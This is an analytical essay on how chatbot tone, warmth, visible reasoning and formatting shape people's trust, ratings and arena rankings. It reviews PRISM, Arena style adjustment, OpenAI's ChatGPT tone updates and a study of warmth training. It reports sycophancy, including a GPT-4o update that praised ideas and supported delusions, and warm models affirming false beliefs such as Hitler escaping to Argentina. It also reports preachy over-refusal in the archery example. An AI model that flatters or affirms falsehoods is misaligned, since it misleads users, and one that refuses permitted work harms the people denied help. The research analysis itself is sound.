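People found the chatbot warmer and more emotionally responsive with emotional thinking than with no thinking. Expert thinking raised the score for understanding and trust by about 10 points, although trust appears in only one of the four questions that make up that score. The differences in competence and in willingness to use the chatbot again weren't statistically significant.

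A promise to use "evidence-based strategies" is a little like the reason "because I have to make copies". It sounds like support for the advice but gives no evidence that this particular suggestion will work. One participant still said the display "affirmed" that the chatbot was using what it considered reliable sources.

The pause may explain part of the effect, since only people who saw thinking waited an extra five seconds. Several of them took the wait as a sign of effort, and one said the chatbot "took time to answer me mindfully". The pause can't explain why emotional thinking scored higher than expert thinking on emotional responsiveness, because both lasted the same amount of time.

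Visible thinking also raised expectations that the suggestions didn't always meet. One participant, who expected a strategic, personal response but got something basic, complained that "the effort displayed did not match the outcome". Others found the emotional version patronising or fake. Each conversation had only one message and one suggestion, so the study can't show whether people would stop noticing such statements after seeing them every day.

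### Reasons in moral advice

Reasons may matter less when people ask what they ought to do. Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2025), in *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification*, gave people advice on a moral dilemma, with or without an argument. People followed the advice no more readily when it came with an argument, whether the researchers attributed it to ChatGPT or to a human moral adviser. The researchers suggest that either kind of advice gives people an easy way out of a difficult choice.

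This contrasts with the health claims, where a plausible explanation swayed more people than a verdict alone. This may be because explanations of health claims often contain facts the reader didn't know. In a dilemma, people may already know the main arguments on each side but be unsure which matters more. For example, telling someone that lying is wrong doesn't help much if they are struggling with the fact that the truth would hurt someone.

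Krügel and colleagues' design can separate the effect of a verdict from the effect of adding an argument, because it can present the same verdict with or without an argument. It can't show whether people would recognise a bad moral argument, because that would require giving them good and bad arguments for the same advice.

In *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise* (2025), Dillion, Mondal and colleagues compared advice from OpenAI's GPT-4o with advice from The Ethicist, a *New York Times* column. Americans rated the AI's advice as slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct.

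The result shows that people thought well of the AI's advice, but not why. A rater might have agreed with its verdict, admired its reasoning or liked its prose. Advice from two different writers can differ in all three. Separate ratings for "correct" and "thoughtful" don't solve this, because someone who likes an answer may rate it higher on everything. In the experiment by Hosking and colleagues, crowdworkers seemed to rate answers they disliked lower on everything.

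A clearer test would change one part at a time. For the question about apologising to a sister, every answer could recommend an apology. One version could say that the shouting hurt her, a second that apologies are good manners, and a third could give the first reason in more elegant prose. People who preferred the first version to the second would be responding to the reason, and people who preferred the third to the first would be responding to the writing. Ratings from people who thought no apology was due could also show whether they recognised a good reason for advice they rejected.

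### When reasons help people catch mistakes

Despite these findings, it can still be useful for AI systems to give reasons. Without a reason, a person who doubts an answer has to trust it, reject it or work out the question alone. A fifth of the people who got verdicts without explanations from Sergeeva and colleagues' fact-checker asked for explanations so that they could judge its advice.

Reasons are most useful when checking them is easier than doing the task from scratch. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023) showed this in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, where people solved mazes with help from a simulated AI. How often they accepted the AI's wrong answers depended on how hard the maze was, how hard the explanation was to follow and how much money was at stake. People seem to weigh the effort of checking against what they might gain from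 it, so ignoring a long explanation of an easy question isn't necessarily careless.

A similar difference may explain why the longer explanations that Steyvers and colleagues tested did poorly. Anyone can see whether a highlighted path through a maze runs into a wall, but a hundred words about momentum are hard to check for someone who has forgotten their physics, and may only make the answer look more thorough.

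Contradictions are also fairly easy to notice, because the reader needs only the text. Someone who has never heard of Miami could still see that a city can't be in California and on the Atlantic coast. But consistency is weak evidence that an answer is right, since a false story can be consistent too. A contradiction doesn't prove that an answer is wrong either, as the Miami example shows. Sun and colleagues cite research that found that the reasoning a model displays may not match how it reached its answer. A flaw in that reasoning is a good reason to check the answer elsewhere, but not to believe the opposite.

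Gaps in reasoning are harder to spot than contradictions. P6, whom Yun and colleagues interviewed, missed one when the AI inferred from his silence about national stability that he didn't care about it. Danry and colleagues cite research suggesting that people often don't engage with an explanation unless something makes them. In an earlier experiment of their own, people judged logic better when an AI phrased its explanations as questions than when it stated them. For P6, such a question might have been, "If you never mentioned it, does that mean you don't care?"

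Knowing that an AI's answer is doubtful doesn't always help people give a better one. When Steyvers and colleagues looked only at answers whose wording matched the model's internal confidence, people were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Their own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not improve, probably because they didn't know enough to replace a doubtful answer with a correct one. A warning is more useful to someone who can look the answer up or ask an expert, but participants in these experiments mostly had to decide on the spot.

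## What large sets of ratings and surveys show

In large collections of ratings, people ask AI models about whatever they like and score the replies. These collections cover more topics and people than an experiment can, but the answers in them differ in many ways at once. A quality associated with high scores may therefore not cause them.

### What people asked for and what they scored highly

Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, asked 1,500 people from 75 countries to show on a scale from 0 to 100 how far they agreed that various qualities were important in an AI. Participants then held up to six conversations each, some on controversial topics or their own values. Up to four models from a pool of 21 replied to each opening message, and participants rated every reply from "Terrible" to "Perfect", recorded as 1 to 100.

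People largely agreed that answers should be factual, fluent and helpful, with average ratings of 86 to 89. They disagreed about whether an AI should reflect their own values. The average rating for this was 54, with a standard deviation of 26, so many people didn't consider it important at all.

After each conversation, participants also rated their reasons for choosing the reply they liked best. These reasons correlated only weakly with their survey answers. Kirk and colleagues suggest that people may find it hard to describe their preferences in the abstract, or may say what they think they ought to say. A sincere preference can also be irrelevant to a particular conversation. For example, someone who cares about safety will probably choose between soup recipes for other reasons.

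Some fairly superficial features raised the scores. Longer replies scored higher, even though the researchers had told the models to keep to about 50 words (the average reply was 89). Numbered points also raised scores, as did ending with a question such as "Would you like to know more?" Refusals scored lowest, and phrases like "As an AI, I don't have personal opinions" also lowered scores.

Together, such features explained only 6% of the variation in scores. People differ a great deal in how they rate the same text. Eight participants typed "hello" and got the reply "Hello! How can I assist you today?", and their scores ranged from 21 to 100. In 40 cases where different people rated the same reply to the same message, the highest and lowest scores were 35 points apart on average. When one person rated identical replies, the gap was about 6 points.

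PRISM records people's opinions of the replies without checking the replies' accuracy, so it can't show whether people who valued factual answers rated them higher. People who care about facts can still miss errors, as the crowdworkers often did in assertive answers.

People's stated preferences for AI behaviour seem fairly stable. For *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) brought back 530 of the participants in September 2025 and showed them the descriptions of good AI behaviour they had written in 2023. 92% agreed that their old description still reflected their preferences, although the share using AI every day had risen from 5% to 32%.

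### Reasoning, nuance and rudeness

*Human Preferences for Constructive Interactions in Language Model Alignment* (Kyrychenko, Roozenbeek and colleagues, 2025) examined 7,960 PRISM conversations to see which qualities went with high scores. The study used Google Jigsaw's Perspective API, which estimates the probability that a text has a given quality, such as nuance (bringing in several points of view) or toxicity (rudeness likely to drive people away). Reasoning and nuance usually came together, so the researchers multiplied their probabilities to make a single measure.

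The analysis had two outcomes, whether a reply got the highest score of those on the screen and what score it got. The table shows how each changed when the measure of a quality rose by 0.1 and the other qualities stayed the same.

| Quality of the reply | Odds of getting the top score | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning and nuance | +11% | +13% |
| Curiosity | +3% | −2% |
| Personal story | −4% | −6% |
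| Toxicity | +8% | −6% |

These percentages follow from the published coefficients. For reasoning and nuance, the coefficient for the top score is 1.036, so a rise of 0.1 multiplies the odds by $e^{0.1 \times 1.036}$, an increase of about 11%. The paper gives 18% because it divides the effect of a rise from 0 to 1 by ten, which overstates the effect of a small step.

Reasoning and nuance had the strongest link with both outcomes. The same step was associated with an 8% rise in the odds of the top score when people talked about anything they liked, 14% when they talked about their values and 16% when they talked about controversial subjects. People can appreciate reasons even when they would be persuaded without them, so this doesn't necessarily conflict with the experiment in which people followed moral advice just as readily without an argument.

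Toxic replies scored lower on average but were more likely to get the highest score in a comparison. This can happen when a rude reply divides people. Suppose four people each rate one rude reply and three polite ones. All four give the polite replies 70, but two give the rude reply 80 and the other two give it 5. The rude reply comes first for half of the people, twice as often as chance would predict, yet its average is only 42.5. A developer who kept only the top-rated replies would conclude that people like rudeness and miss how strongly the other half disliked it.

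The link between toxicity and coming first was clear only in controversial conversations, and its size is uncertain. People who wrote rude messages also tended to score rude replies higher.

Kyrychenko and colleagues split participants by whether they thought it important for an AI to reflect their values or cultural perspectives. Those who did gave lower scores to reasoning and nuance than the others, and higher scores to curiosity, which includes asking follow-up questions. On the face of it, people who care more about value alignment are less interested in an answer's reasons.

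That may be too strong, because the combined measure can't separate reasoning from balance. Suppose a woman believes that children owe their parents care in old age, and wants an AI that shares her outlook. She might welcome good reasons for her view but still mark down a reply that gives equal space to the opposite one. Her low score would look like a dislike of reasoning, even though she objected only to the balance. A direct test would compare replies that argue well for one side with replies that set out both.

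### Less human-like answers

Personal stories lowered scores in PRISM, and Cheng, Yu and Jurafsky (2025), in *HUMT DUMT*, found a similar pattern for human-like wording in general. Their measure uses GPT-2, an early language model, to estimate how likely a text is to follow "he said" or "she said" compared with "it said":

$$T(s) = \ln\frac{P(s \text{ after "he said" or "she said"})}{P(s \text{ after "it said"})}$$

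Here, $s$ is the text and $P$ is the probability GPT-2 gives it. "Hello!" scores above zero because it is more likely to come from a person than from a thing, while computer code scores below zero. Scores tend to be higher for text with warm language and words such as "I", and lower for text with long words and analytical writing.

In all five collections of preferences that Cheng and colleagues examined, the preferred answers were less human-like on average. The gap was widest in PRISM, but still small. Human-likeness there averaged about 0.08 for the answers people passed over and 0.04 for those they preferred, which makes the preferred ones about 4% less human-like. (The paper's text swaps the two numbers, apparently by mistake.) For greetings, people seemed to prefer slightly more human-like replies, though that difference wasn't statistically significant.

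The losing answers often had faults besides their tone. Asked how to make some code run asynchronously, one model wrote "No problem, I can help you with that!" and another listed several ways to do it. People had good reason to prefer the second, whatever they thought of its tone. Cheng and colleagues trained a model to sound less human and compared it with the original on 500 prompts. Raters preferred the new version for 40% of prompts and the original for 36%, a difference that could be due to chance. Some called the new version "less wordy", and one disliked an AI "implying that it's sorry". Others preferred the original because it was friendlier.

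People give higher ratings to some kinds of human-like behaviour. In PRISM-X, Kirk and colleagues had participants talk to four versions of a model, including two trained further on the original PRISM ratings. An LLM judge scored the replies from 1 to 10 on several traits. After controlling for length and the other traits, the researchers found that each extra point on a trait was associated with the following change in people's 0-to-100 ratings.

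| Trait | Change in rating per point |
|---|---|
| Specific, tailored content | +4.9 |
| Sycophancy | +2.3 |
| Acting like a friend | +1.1 |
| Taking clear positions | no detectable change |

The two versions trained on ratings scored about half a point higher than the others on each of the first three traits. People preferred these versions, but Kirk and colleagues worry that flattery and closeness could harm users over a longer period than the experiment covered.

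These results are also compatible with the experiments in which a conversational tone made a chatbot more credible, partly because preference studies measure which answer people choose, while the experiments measured how much people believed an answer. A man comparing two answers about ginger and cancer may pick the shorter one because it gets to the point. If he sees only the chatty one, he may still believe it more than he would have believed the shorter one on its own. The experiments also kept the false claims the same in both styles, while the answers in a preference dataset can differ in how useful they are.

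A single score for "human-likeness" would also combine traits that people react to differently, such as humor and empathy. Jonas and Taddicken, in *Empathic, humorous, and…trustworthy?*, had Germans rate an AI voice moment by moment as it talked about science. Ratings of its trustworthiness dipped briefly after jokes and were higher for expressions of empathy, though the effect of empathy was less pronounced.

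### Taking style out of a ranking

Public rankings of AI models depend on votes. On Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena), a visitor asks a question, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. Arena ranks the models with the Bradley-Terry formula, which developers also use to turn choices into scores. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) explains that Arena uses this formula instead of a plain win rate because a win rate ignores how strong the opponents were.

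To adjust for style, Arena adds terms for visible differences between the two answers:

$$P(A \text{ wins}) = \sigma\left(\beta_A - \beta_B + \sum_f \gamma_f \Delta_f\right), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

$\beta_A$ and $\beta_B$ are the strengths of the two models after allowing for style. Each $f$ is a style feature, such as length or the number of lists. $\Delta_f$ is how much more of that feature A's answer has than B's, in standard deviations, and $\gamma_f$ is how much voters tend to favour it. $\sum_f$ adds up the contributions of all the features. The total is the log-odds of A winning, which $\sigma$ turns into a probability. Fitting the formula to the votes estimates all the strengths and style effects together.

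The length comparison starts with the difference between the two answers' word counts, divided by their sum. If A has 300 words and B has 100, the result is 200/400, or 0.5. Answers of 900 and 300 words also give 0.5, so only the ratio of the two lengths matters.

Suppose model A beats model B 60% of the time. The log-odds are $\ln(0.6/0.4)$, or 0.405. If A's longer, tidier answers account for 0.25 of that, 0.155 remains, and $\sigma(0.155)$ is about 0.54. We would therefore expect A to win about 54% of the time if both models wrote in the same style. *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (2024) describes the method's purpose as estimating what people would prefer if every model had the same style.

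*RSI Arena* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that, in estimates Arena published in 2024, an answer one standard deviation longer had an advantage of 0.249 in log-odds, enough to win 56% of votes between equally strong models. Lists, headings and bold text each added 0.031 or less. Arena's ranking changed when it was adjusted for length and formatting, and visitors have seen the adjusted version by default since May 2025.

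*What Wins a Vote?* (Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent, 2026) analysed about 137,000 votes on 116 models from Compar:IA, a French government arena. Adjusting for formatting alone moved some models far in the standings. These are some of the larger changes.

| Model | Rank by votes | Rank after adjusting for formatting |
|---|---|---|
| mistral-medium-2508 | 2 | 15 |
| mistral-large-2512 | 3 | 24 |
| mistral-small-2603 | 9 | 33 |
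| gpt-oss-120b | 37 | 56 |
| gpt-5.3 | 45 | 27 |
| o4-mini | 76 | 63 |

The ratings behind these ranks barely changed, with a correlation of 0.985 between the two versions. When many models have nearly the same rating, a small adjustment can move one past a dozen others. When Zilinskas and colleagues also adjusted for length and language, 36 of the 116 models moved by at least ten places.

Style matters less in some settings. When *Copilot Arena* (2025), which ranks models that write code, adjusted its ranking for the length of the code and how long it took to appear, the broad tiers hardly changed.

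### How much to take out

Length and formatting can make an answer better. Advice on when to see a doctor makes a reply about colds longer and more useful, and bold type on the warning signs helps a worried parent find them. Even if people vote for such replies because they are better, the formula attributes part of the win to length and bold type. It then gives less credit to models that usually write this way, including those that do it well.

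The French data support this concern. Zilinskas and colleagues found that a one-standard-deviation increase in bold text, considered on its own, went with 27% higher odds of winning. This fell to 19% after they controlled for other formatting, and to 11% in a slightly smaller set of votes after they also controlled for length and language. These features appear together so often that nobody can say exactly how much each contributes. Varied vocabulary went with 17% higher odds, but readers can't see it at a glance, and it may simply be a sign of better writing.

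If the adjustment mainly removed bias, adjusted rankings should agree better with independent benchmarks of ability. Zilinskas and colleagues found no good evidence that they do. They recommend publishing both the adjusted and unadjusted rankings so that readers can see which models' ranks depend on presentation.

Huang and colleagues report a case in which longer answers seem to have been a real improvement. They had ten AI systems each train a chatbot from the same starting model, and visitors compared the results with NVIDIA's version. In the first round, the longer answer won 72% of the votes that had a winner. NVIDIA's version scored 1,182 points and the best of the others scored 1,161, which gives NVIDIA's version an expected 53% or so of the votes between the two. Adjusting for length and formatting nearly eliminated the gap, with scores of 1,095 and 1,094.

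Each AI system then got the votes on its own chatbot and three more days to improve it. The typical answer from the chatbot that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash had trained grew from 61 tokens (perhaps 45 words) to 508. Even after the adjustment for length, its gap behind NVIDIA's version shrank from 207 points to 35. The longer answers may have contained things people wanted, or the adjustment formula may have underestimated how much people dislike very short answers, since it assumes that the effect of length follows the same pattern at all lengths.

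The correction can also remove too little. Arena's version adjusts for length, headings, lists and bold text, but not for flattery or a confident tone. In PRISM-X, sycophantic replies got higher ratings even after the researchers adjusted for length. A model that flatters voters in short, plain paragraphs would keep that advantage in a style-adjusted ranking, where it would look like better content.

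### Knowing that an answer may be wrong

Interviews suggest that people would often still choose an answer if they knew it might be wrong, something votes don't measure. In CJR's *AI Versus Accuracy?* (2026), Nick Hagar of Northwestern University describes interviews with twenty people about using AI to find news. All twenty preferred it to going directly to a news publisher. "They know the answers they are getting are not perfect," Hagar said, but they found the convenience worth it for most purposes. In a separate study, 53 people gave similar reasons for liking chatbots, such as tailoring the information to their interests.

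Neither group was large enough to represent the public. The people Hagar interviewed still turned to established outlets for deeper research and important stories, so their answers are consistent with the high value that PRISM participants placed on facts. Someone can care about accuracy and still accept a few mistakes in a quick summary of last night's football.

People who accept that some AI answers are wrong may still not know which ones, and may believe each answer as they read it. Some of those interviewed judged answers by whether they cited a familiar outlet, often without opening the link. One reasoned that because he trusted CNN, he could trust an AI that cited it. This reasoning depends on chatbots reporting their sources correctly, but the Tow Center, a journalism research centre at Columbia University, found in tests that they sometimes misattributed quotes and made up links.

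Klein and Utz (2026), in *Tool or Social Actor?*, examined why people who see conversational AI as a social actor judge its credibility differently from people who see it as a tool. They surveyed users four times, starting with 618 people and ending with 485. Within each survey, how much people enjoyed using the AI and how intelligent it seemed helped explain the difference.

This pattern could arise even if enjoying a chatbot doesn't make it seem more credible. Suppose Anna always enjoys her chatbot more than Ben enjoys his, and always finds it more credible, perhaps because she is keener on technology. A survey would link enjoyment with credibility even if changes in Anna's enjoyment never affected how credible she found the chatbot.

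Klein and Utz used a statistical model that separates lasting differences between people from changes within each person. They compared each person with that person's own average to test whether seeing the AI as more of a social actor than usual led to more enjoyment, and then to a change in how credible the person found it. They found no support for this sequence over time.

That doesn't rule out a brief effect. If a pleasant answer makes someone more trusting for ten minutes, surveys taken much further apart could easily miss the effect, even though the person could act on bad advice in that time.

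## Changes of tone in systems people use

OpenAI changes ChatGPT's tone several times a year, and users often have strong opinions about the changes. Unlike most participants in experiments, these users are asking about their own lives and may be paying for the answers. But a new version usually differs from the old one in more than tone, so it is hard to tell what people are reacting to.

### Fewer disclaimers and reassurances

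On 3 March 2026, OpenAI replaced GPT-5.2 Instant, ChatGPT's default model, with GPT-5.3 Instant. Some users had found the old model preachy and complained on Reddit that it made them feel "infantilized" by assuming they were panicking when they just wanted information, according to Entrepreneur's *ChatGPT's New Update Will 'Reduce the Cringe' Factor* (2026). The model kept reminding people to "take a breath", and one user remarked that nobody has ever calmed down after being told to. Some users cancelled their subscriptions.

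The announcement, OpenAI's *GPT‑5.3 Instant* (2026), says that GPT-5.2 Instant's tone could feel "cringe" and compares its answers with the new model's. In one example, a user wanted help with trajectory calculations for "a really long-distance archery scenario". GPT-5.2 Instant began with "Yes", then explained at length that it couldn't help anyone hit a real target at long range. It listed safer ways to help before giving the standard formula for a projectile's range. GPT-5.3 Instant agreed to help, asked about the bow and the distance, and calculated that an arrow leaving the bow at 91 metres a second would fly about 845 metres without air resistance.

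OpenAI presents this as the removal of a long preamble, but the new model was also willing to calculate the launch angle for a given distance, while GPT-5.2 had declined to help with aiming at real targets. Someone who preferred the new answer might have liked its directness or just wanted the calculation.

Another user asked why they couldn't find love in San Francisco. GPT-5.2 opened by telling them "you're not broken, and it's not just you". GPT-5.3 opened by saying that many smart, attractive people struggle with dating there, usually not because anything is wrong with them. This is still reassurance, although OpenAI says that GPT-5.3 drops the earlier statement and goes straight to the answer. Because the reassurance is now about people in general, it no longer implies that the user feels broken. The new answer is no shorter, with nine numbered points instead of six.

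OpenAI writes that problems of tone, relevance and conversational flow "don't always show up in benchmarks", the standard tests developers use to compare models. A test that checks only whether a medical answer is correct would give it the same mark with or without the phrase "take a breath".

The company also reported that GPT-5.3 made up facts less often than earlier models. On high-stakes subjects such as medicine and law, the reduction was 26.8% when it could search the web and 19.7% when it couldn't. In conversations that users had flagged for factual errors, the reductions were 22.5% and 9.6%. These reductions are relative, so if earlier models had made something up in 10 answers out of 100, a 26.8% reduction would leave about 7.

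A user who liked the new model better may therefore have been responding to its tone, its fewer refusals or its more accurate facts. In another of OpenAI's examples, about the biggest baseball signing of the 2025–26 off-season, GPT-5.2 described a deal from the year before and GPT-5.3 named the right one. A user could have preferred the second answer for its accuracy alone. One change can also affect how people judge another, since someone who is no longer annoyed may judge the same facts more generously. To measure the effect of tone, OpenAI would have to give randomly chosen users a version of GPT-5.2 that differed only in its phrasing.

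Comments on social media are even harder to interpret. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI makes ChatGPT feel less 'cringe' with GPT-5.3 Instant update* (2026) reports that some people welcomed the directness, while others used the occasion to criticise OpenAI's contract with the US Department of Defense. Still others wanted OpenAI to bring back GPT-4o, which it had retired from ChatGPT three weeks earlier.

OpenAI soon had to correct the new model too. The model's answer about baseball ends with an offer that begins "If you want" and promises "an interesting signal" about the sport's future. In its *Model Release Notes* thirteen days after the launch, OpenAI announced an update to reduce such teasers and gave "If you want…" as an example.

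### An update that users liked in tests

Users complained that GPT-5.2's answers were condescending. An April 2025 update to GPT-4o had the opposite problem. An older edition of OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* describes the update as improving the model's memory and its skill at science and mathematics. Users soon reported that ChatGPT was praising almost any idea and even supporting delusions, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025). OpenAI finished the rollout on a Friday and began restoring the previous version the following Monday.

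OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that several reward signals score each answer during training, and that their relative weights affect how the model behaves. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened its main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Suppose an answer that corrects the user scores 8 on the main signal and 4 on the thumbs signal, while one that agrees with the user scores 5 and 9. If the main signal counts for 80% of the total, the correction scores higher, 7.2 to 5.8. If each signal counts for half, the agreeing answer scores higher, 7 to 6.

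Before the release, the updated model generally did well on OpenAI's own test questions. The company also ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small number of users to compare their reactions with other people's, and those users seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, and some worried about its tone and style. But OpenAI had no test for sycophancy at that stage, and it released the update because of the positive response from users. It later said this was "the wrong call".

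The testers' unease about tone could have been a useful warning of problems with the advice, which less gushing wording would not have fixed. According to OpenAI, the new version also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

People liked the update in a test, but many complained about it days later. These could have been different people, but one person might easily do both. A woman who shows ChatGPT her business plan may enjoy being told that it is brilliant and click the thumbs-up. After ChatGPT has called her next four plans brilliant too, the praise is worth very little. OpenAI wrote in an earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and hadn't fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. The experiments in which people rated sycophantic answers highly had the same limitation, because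 they mostly measured reactions to a single conversation.

### Complaints that GPT-5 was cold

When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it planned to remove all its earlier models from ChatGPT. Users who were attached to GPT-4o objected, and many called GPT-5 "cold". Just over 24 hours after announcing GPT-4o's removal, the company said it would bring the model back, according to Tangermann in *OpenAI Announces That It's Making GPT-5 More Sycophantic After User Backlash*.

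Tone was only one of their complaints. TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI tweaks GPT-5 to make it 'warmer and less annoying'* (2025) reports that people found the answers shorter and the model slower, and that even paying customers could send fewer messages. Some suspected OpenAI of shortening answers to save money. Someone who had just lost a familiar model and was getting less for the same subscription might well have found the new one cold however its answers were worded.

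OpenAI responded by making GPT-5 "warmer and friendlier", adding phrases such as "Good question" and "Great start". In a statement quoted in Tom's Guide's *OpenAI just made GPT-5 'warmer and friendlier' with a big personality update*, it described these as genuine and "not flattery", and said internal tests showed no rise in sycophancy. This is possible, since a model can become warmer without agreeing more, but OpenAI did not say in the statement what the tests measured.

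Some users disliked the new touches. One complained in a post on OpenAI's forum, *Mob Rule and Sycophancy*, that "Great question!" was now "leaking into responses". Chief executive Sam Altman said users would soon be able to adjust the style themselves, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates GPT-5 tone to sound warmer after user feedback*. By January 2026, ChatGPT had settings for traits such as warmth and emoji use. These settings help people who know what they want, but OpenAI still has to choose a default for everyone else.

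### Tone and accuracy in later versions

OpenAI kept adjusting that default during 2026. The table lists changes it announced to the style of ChatGPT's everyday models, and any changes in accuracy it reported with them.

| Date in 2026 | Model | Change of manner | Reported change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 January | GPT-5.2 Instant | More conversational | None |
| 10 February | GPT-5.2 Instant | More measured | None |
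| 3 March | GPT-5.3 Instant | Fewer disclaimers and reassurances | 9.6% to 26.8% fewer made-up facts |
| 16 March | GPT-5.3 Instant | Fewer teasers | None |
| 5 May | GPT-5.5 Instant | More natural and concise | 37.3% fewer inaccuracies on one test |
| 28 May | GPT-5.5 Instant | More natural, with fewer bullet points | None |
| August | GPT-5.6 Sol | Less detail and formatting, more consistent tone | 68% fewer answers with a factual error |
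| 29 October | GPT-6 Luna | Shorter and less flattering | More factual errors |

The January change comes closest to a change of tone alone, because OpenAI describes it as an update to the hidden instructions that set the model's personality. In a February update less than three weeks later, the company made the same model more measured. The Decoder's *OpenAI says ChatGPT update improves response style and quality* (2026) reports that Altman called the February update "Not a huge change". The release notes include no figures on how users responded to either update.

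The larger releases changed both tone and accuracy. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.5 Instant* (2026) promises a more natural conversational tone and more accurate answers; SiliconANGLE (2026) reported the 37.3% figure. Mirchandani's *OpenAI just made GPT-5.5 Instant more fun to talk to* (2026) reports that OpenAI made the model more conversational again in June. In August, OpenAI's *Improving GPT-5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* compared the new model with GPT-5.5 Instant on financial, medical and legal questions. The Decoder's *OpenAI improves GPT-5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* notes that nobody has independently verified those results.

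OpenAI added GPT-6 to ChatGPT on 7 October, with a model called Sol for paid plans and a weaker one, Luna, for free users and the cheaper Go plan, according to its *ChatGPT release notes*. Three weeks later, OpenAI made Luna more concise and less flattering. Infobae's *ChatGPT gratis responde más corto y adula menos, pero cometió más errores* (2026) reports that the updated version made more factual errors than the 7 October one on all six of OpenAI's measures, though fewer than the August model. The updated version also scored lower on OpenAI's health tests.

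| | 7 October version | 29 October version |
|---|---|---|
| HealthBench, adjusted for length | 50.4 | 48.2 |
| HealthBench Hard | 27.2 | 22.8 |
| HealthBench Consensus | 95.0 | 93.3 |
| HealthBench Professional | 48.2 | 47.4 |
| MentalHealthBench | 51.7 | 48.7 |
| Average length of answer, in characters | 3,361 | 2,970 |

These results don't mean that flattery had been keeping Luna accurate. The answers also became 12% shorter, and a shorter answer can leave out advice that is scored on a health test. But the shorter length doesn't obviously explain the factual errors, because an answer with fewer claims usually has fewer chances to be wrong. Something else in the update may have caused them. It's also unclear how much the flattery fell, because OpenAI's note included no sample conversations or comparative results on it, as the website Mixed pointed out.

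OpenAI's updates don't show whether a change of tone affects accuracy, because the company changed other things at the same time. Errors fell with the tone change in March and rose with the one in October.

### Five models trained to sound warmer

Researchers can change the tone of a single answer without changing its claims, as in the experiments on warm wording. They can be less sure that training a model on such answers will leave its claims unchanged when it answers new questions.

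Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, tested this with five models: two versions of Llama, one of Mistral, one of Qwen, and GPT-4o. They collected 1,617 of people's conversations with ChatGPT, containing 3,667 answers, and used GPT-4o to rewrite each answer in a warmer style. They then trained all five models further on the rewritten answers. After this training, the models scored higher on a computer measure of warmth, and human raters also judged them warmer.

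*Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), a preprint of the study, includes the rewriting instructions for GPT-4o. The model had to write with empathy, reassurance and an informal style, as if talking to a trusted friend, while preserving all factual details, adding little text and avoiding emojis.

The researchers compared the warm and original models on trivia, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medical questions. They also added remarks to the questions, such as an expression of sadness or a false belief. In all, they analysed over 400,000 responses. GPT-4o marked the answers, and people checked a sample of its marks.

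The original models got between 4% and 35% of the plain questions wrong, depending on the task. Warmth training raised the error rate on these questions by an average of 7.4 percentage points. The increase was 8.6 points for medical questions, 8.4 for misconceptions, 5.4 for conspiracy theories and 4.9 for trivia. The increase was larger in some of the other conditions.

| User's message | Extra errors by the warm models, in percentage points |
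|---|---|
| Question only | 7.4 |
| Question with admiration or deference towards the model | 5.2 |
| Question with sadness | 11.9 |
| Question with a false belief | 11.0 |
| Question with a false belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

The paper's abstract gives a range of 10 to 30 points, which must describe particular models or conditions, since none of the four tasks averaged more than 8.6 points on plain questions. A press release from the Oxford Internet Institute (2026), where the researchers work, reports this as "between 10 and 30 per cent more mistakes", which is a different claim. If a model's error rate rises from 10% to 20%, the increase is 10 percentage points, but the model makes twice as many mistakes.

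The warm models were about 40% more likely than the originals to affirm false beliefs. One user in the tests thought Hitler had escaped to Argentina. The original model replied that he had killed himself in Berlin. The warm model invited the user to "dive into this intriguing piece of history together" and said declassified American documents supported the idea of an escape.

The user's false belief accounts for only about 4 of the 11 extra errors per 100 in this condition, because the warm models already made about 7 more errors per 100 when the user stated no belief. In another example, a user asked whether the moon landings were real without giving an opinion, and the warm model replied that opinions differed. It had no user opinion to agree with, so its mistake looks more like a general tendency to avoid contradicting people.

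### Was warmth responsible?

Further training can damage a model, so Ibrahim and colleagues checked other explanations for the rise in errors. The warm models did about as well as the originals on standard tests of general knowledge and mathematics, except for the smallest, which lost 8.6 points on general knowledge. They also refused harmful requests at similar rates. Their answers were shorter, averaging 734 characters compared with 877, but adjusting for length only reduced the rise in errors from 7.4 points to 7.0.

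The best check was to train three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold style (direct, concise and emotionally neutral). Compared with the original models, their error rates ranged from 3 percentage points higher to 13 lower. In 79% of the comparisons, the cold models made significantly fewer errors than the warm ones. If further training itself were the main problem, the cold models should have got worse too.

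The researchers also gave three of the original models written instructions to be warm, without further training. The effect was similar but smaller and less consistent. When users stated a false belief, accuracy fell by up to 14 points for Qwen and 12 for the larger Llama.

The study gives good evidence that this kind of warmth training makes models less accurate. It is less clear that friendliness was the cause, because GPT-4o's instructions also included validating people's feelings. Validating a feeling is different from endorsing a belief, but a model could easily learn to do both. If someone writes that they feel low and think the Earth is flat, the reply "I'm sorry you're feeling low. The Earth is round, though" is warm and correct. A model trained on thousands of validating answers might validate the belief about the Earth as well.

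Some of the rewritten answers may also have softened the facts. The researchers compared 50 of the 3,667 rewritten answers with the originals. If 2% of the rewrites had contained a factual change, a random sample of 50 would have missed all of them about 36% of the time. Ordinary copying mistakes wouldn't explain the results, because the cold rewrites came from the same conversations. But a writer trying to be kind is more likely to blur an unwelcome fact than one trying to be brief.

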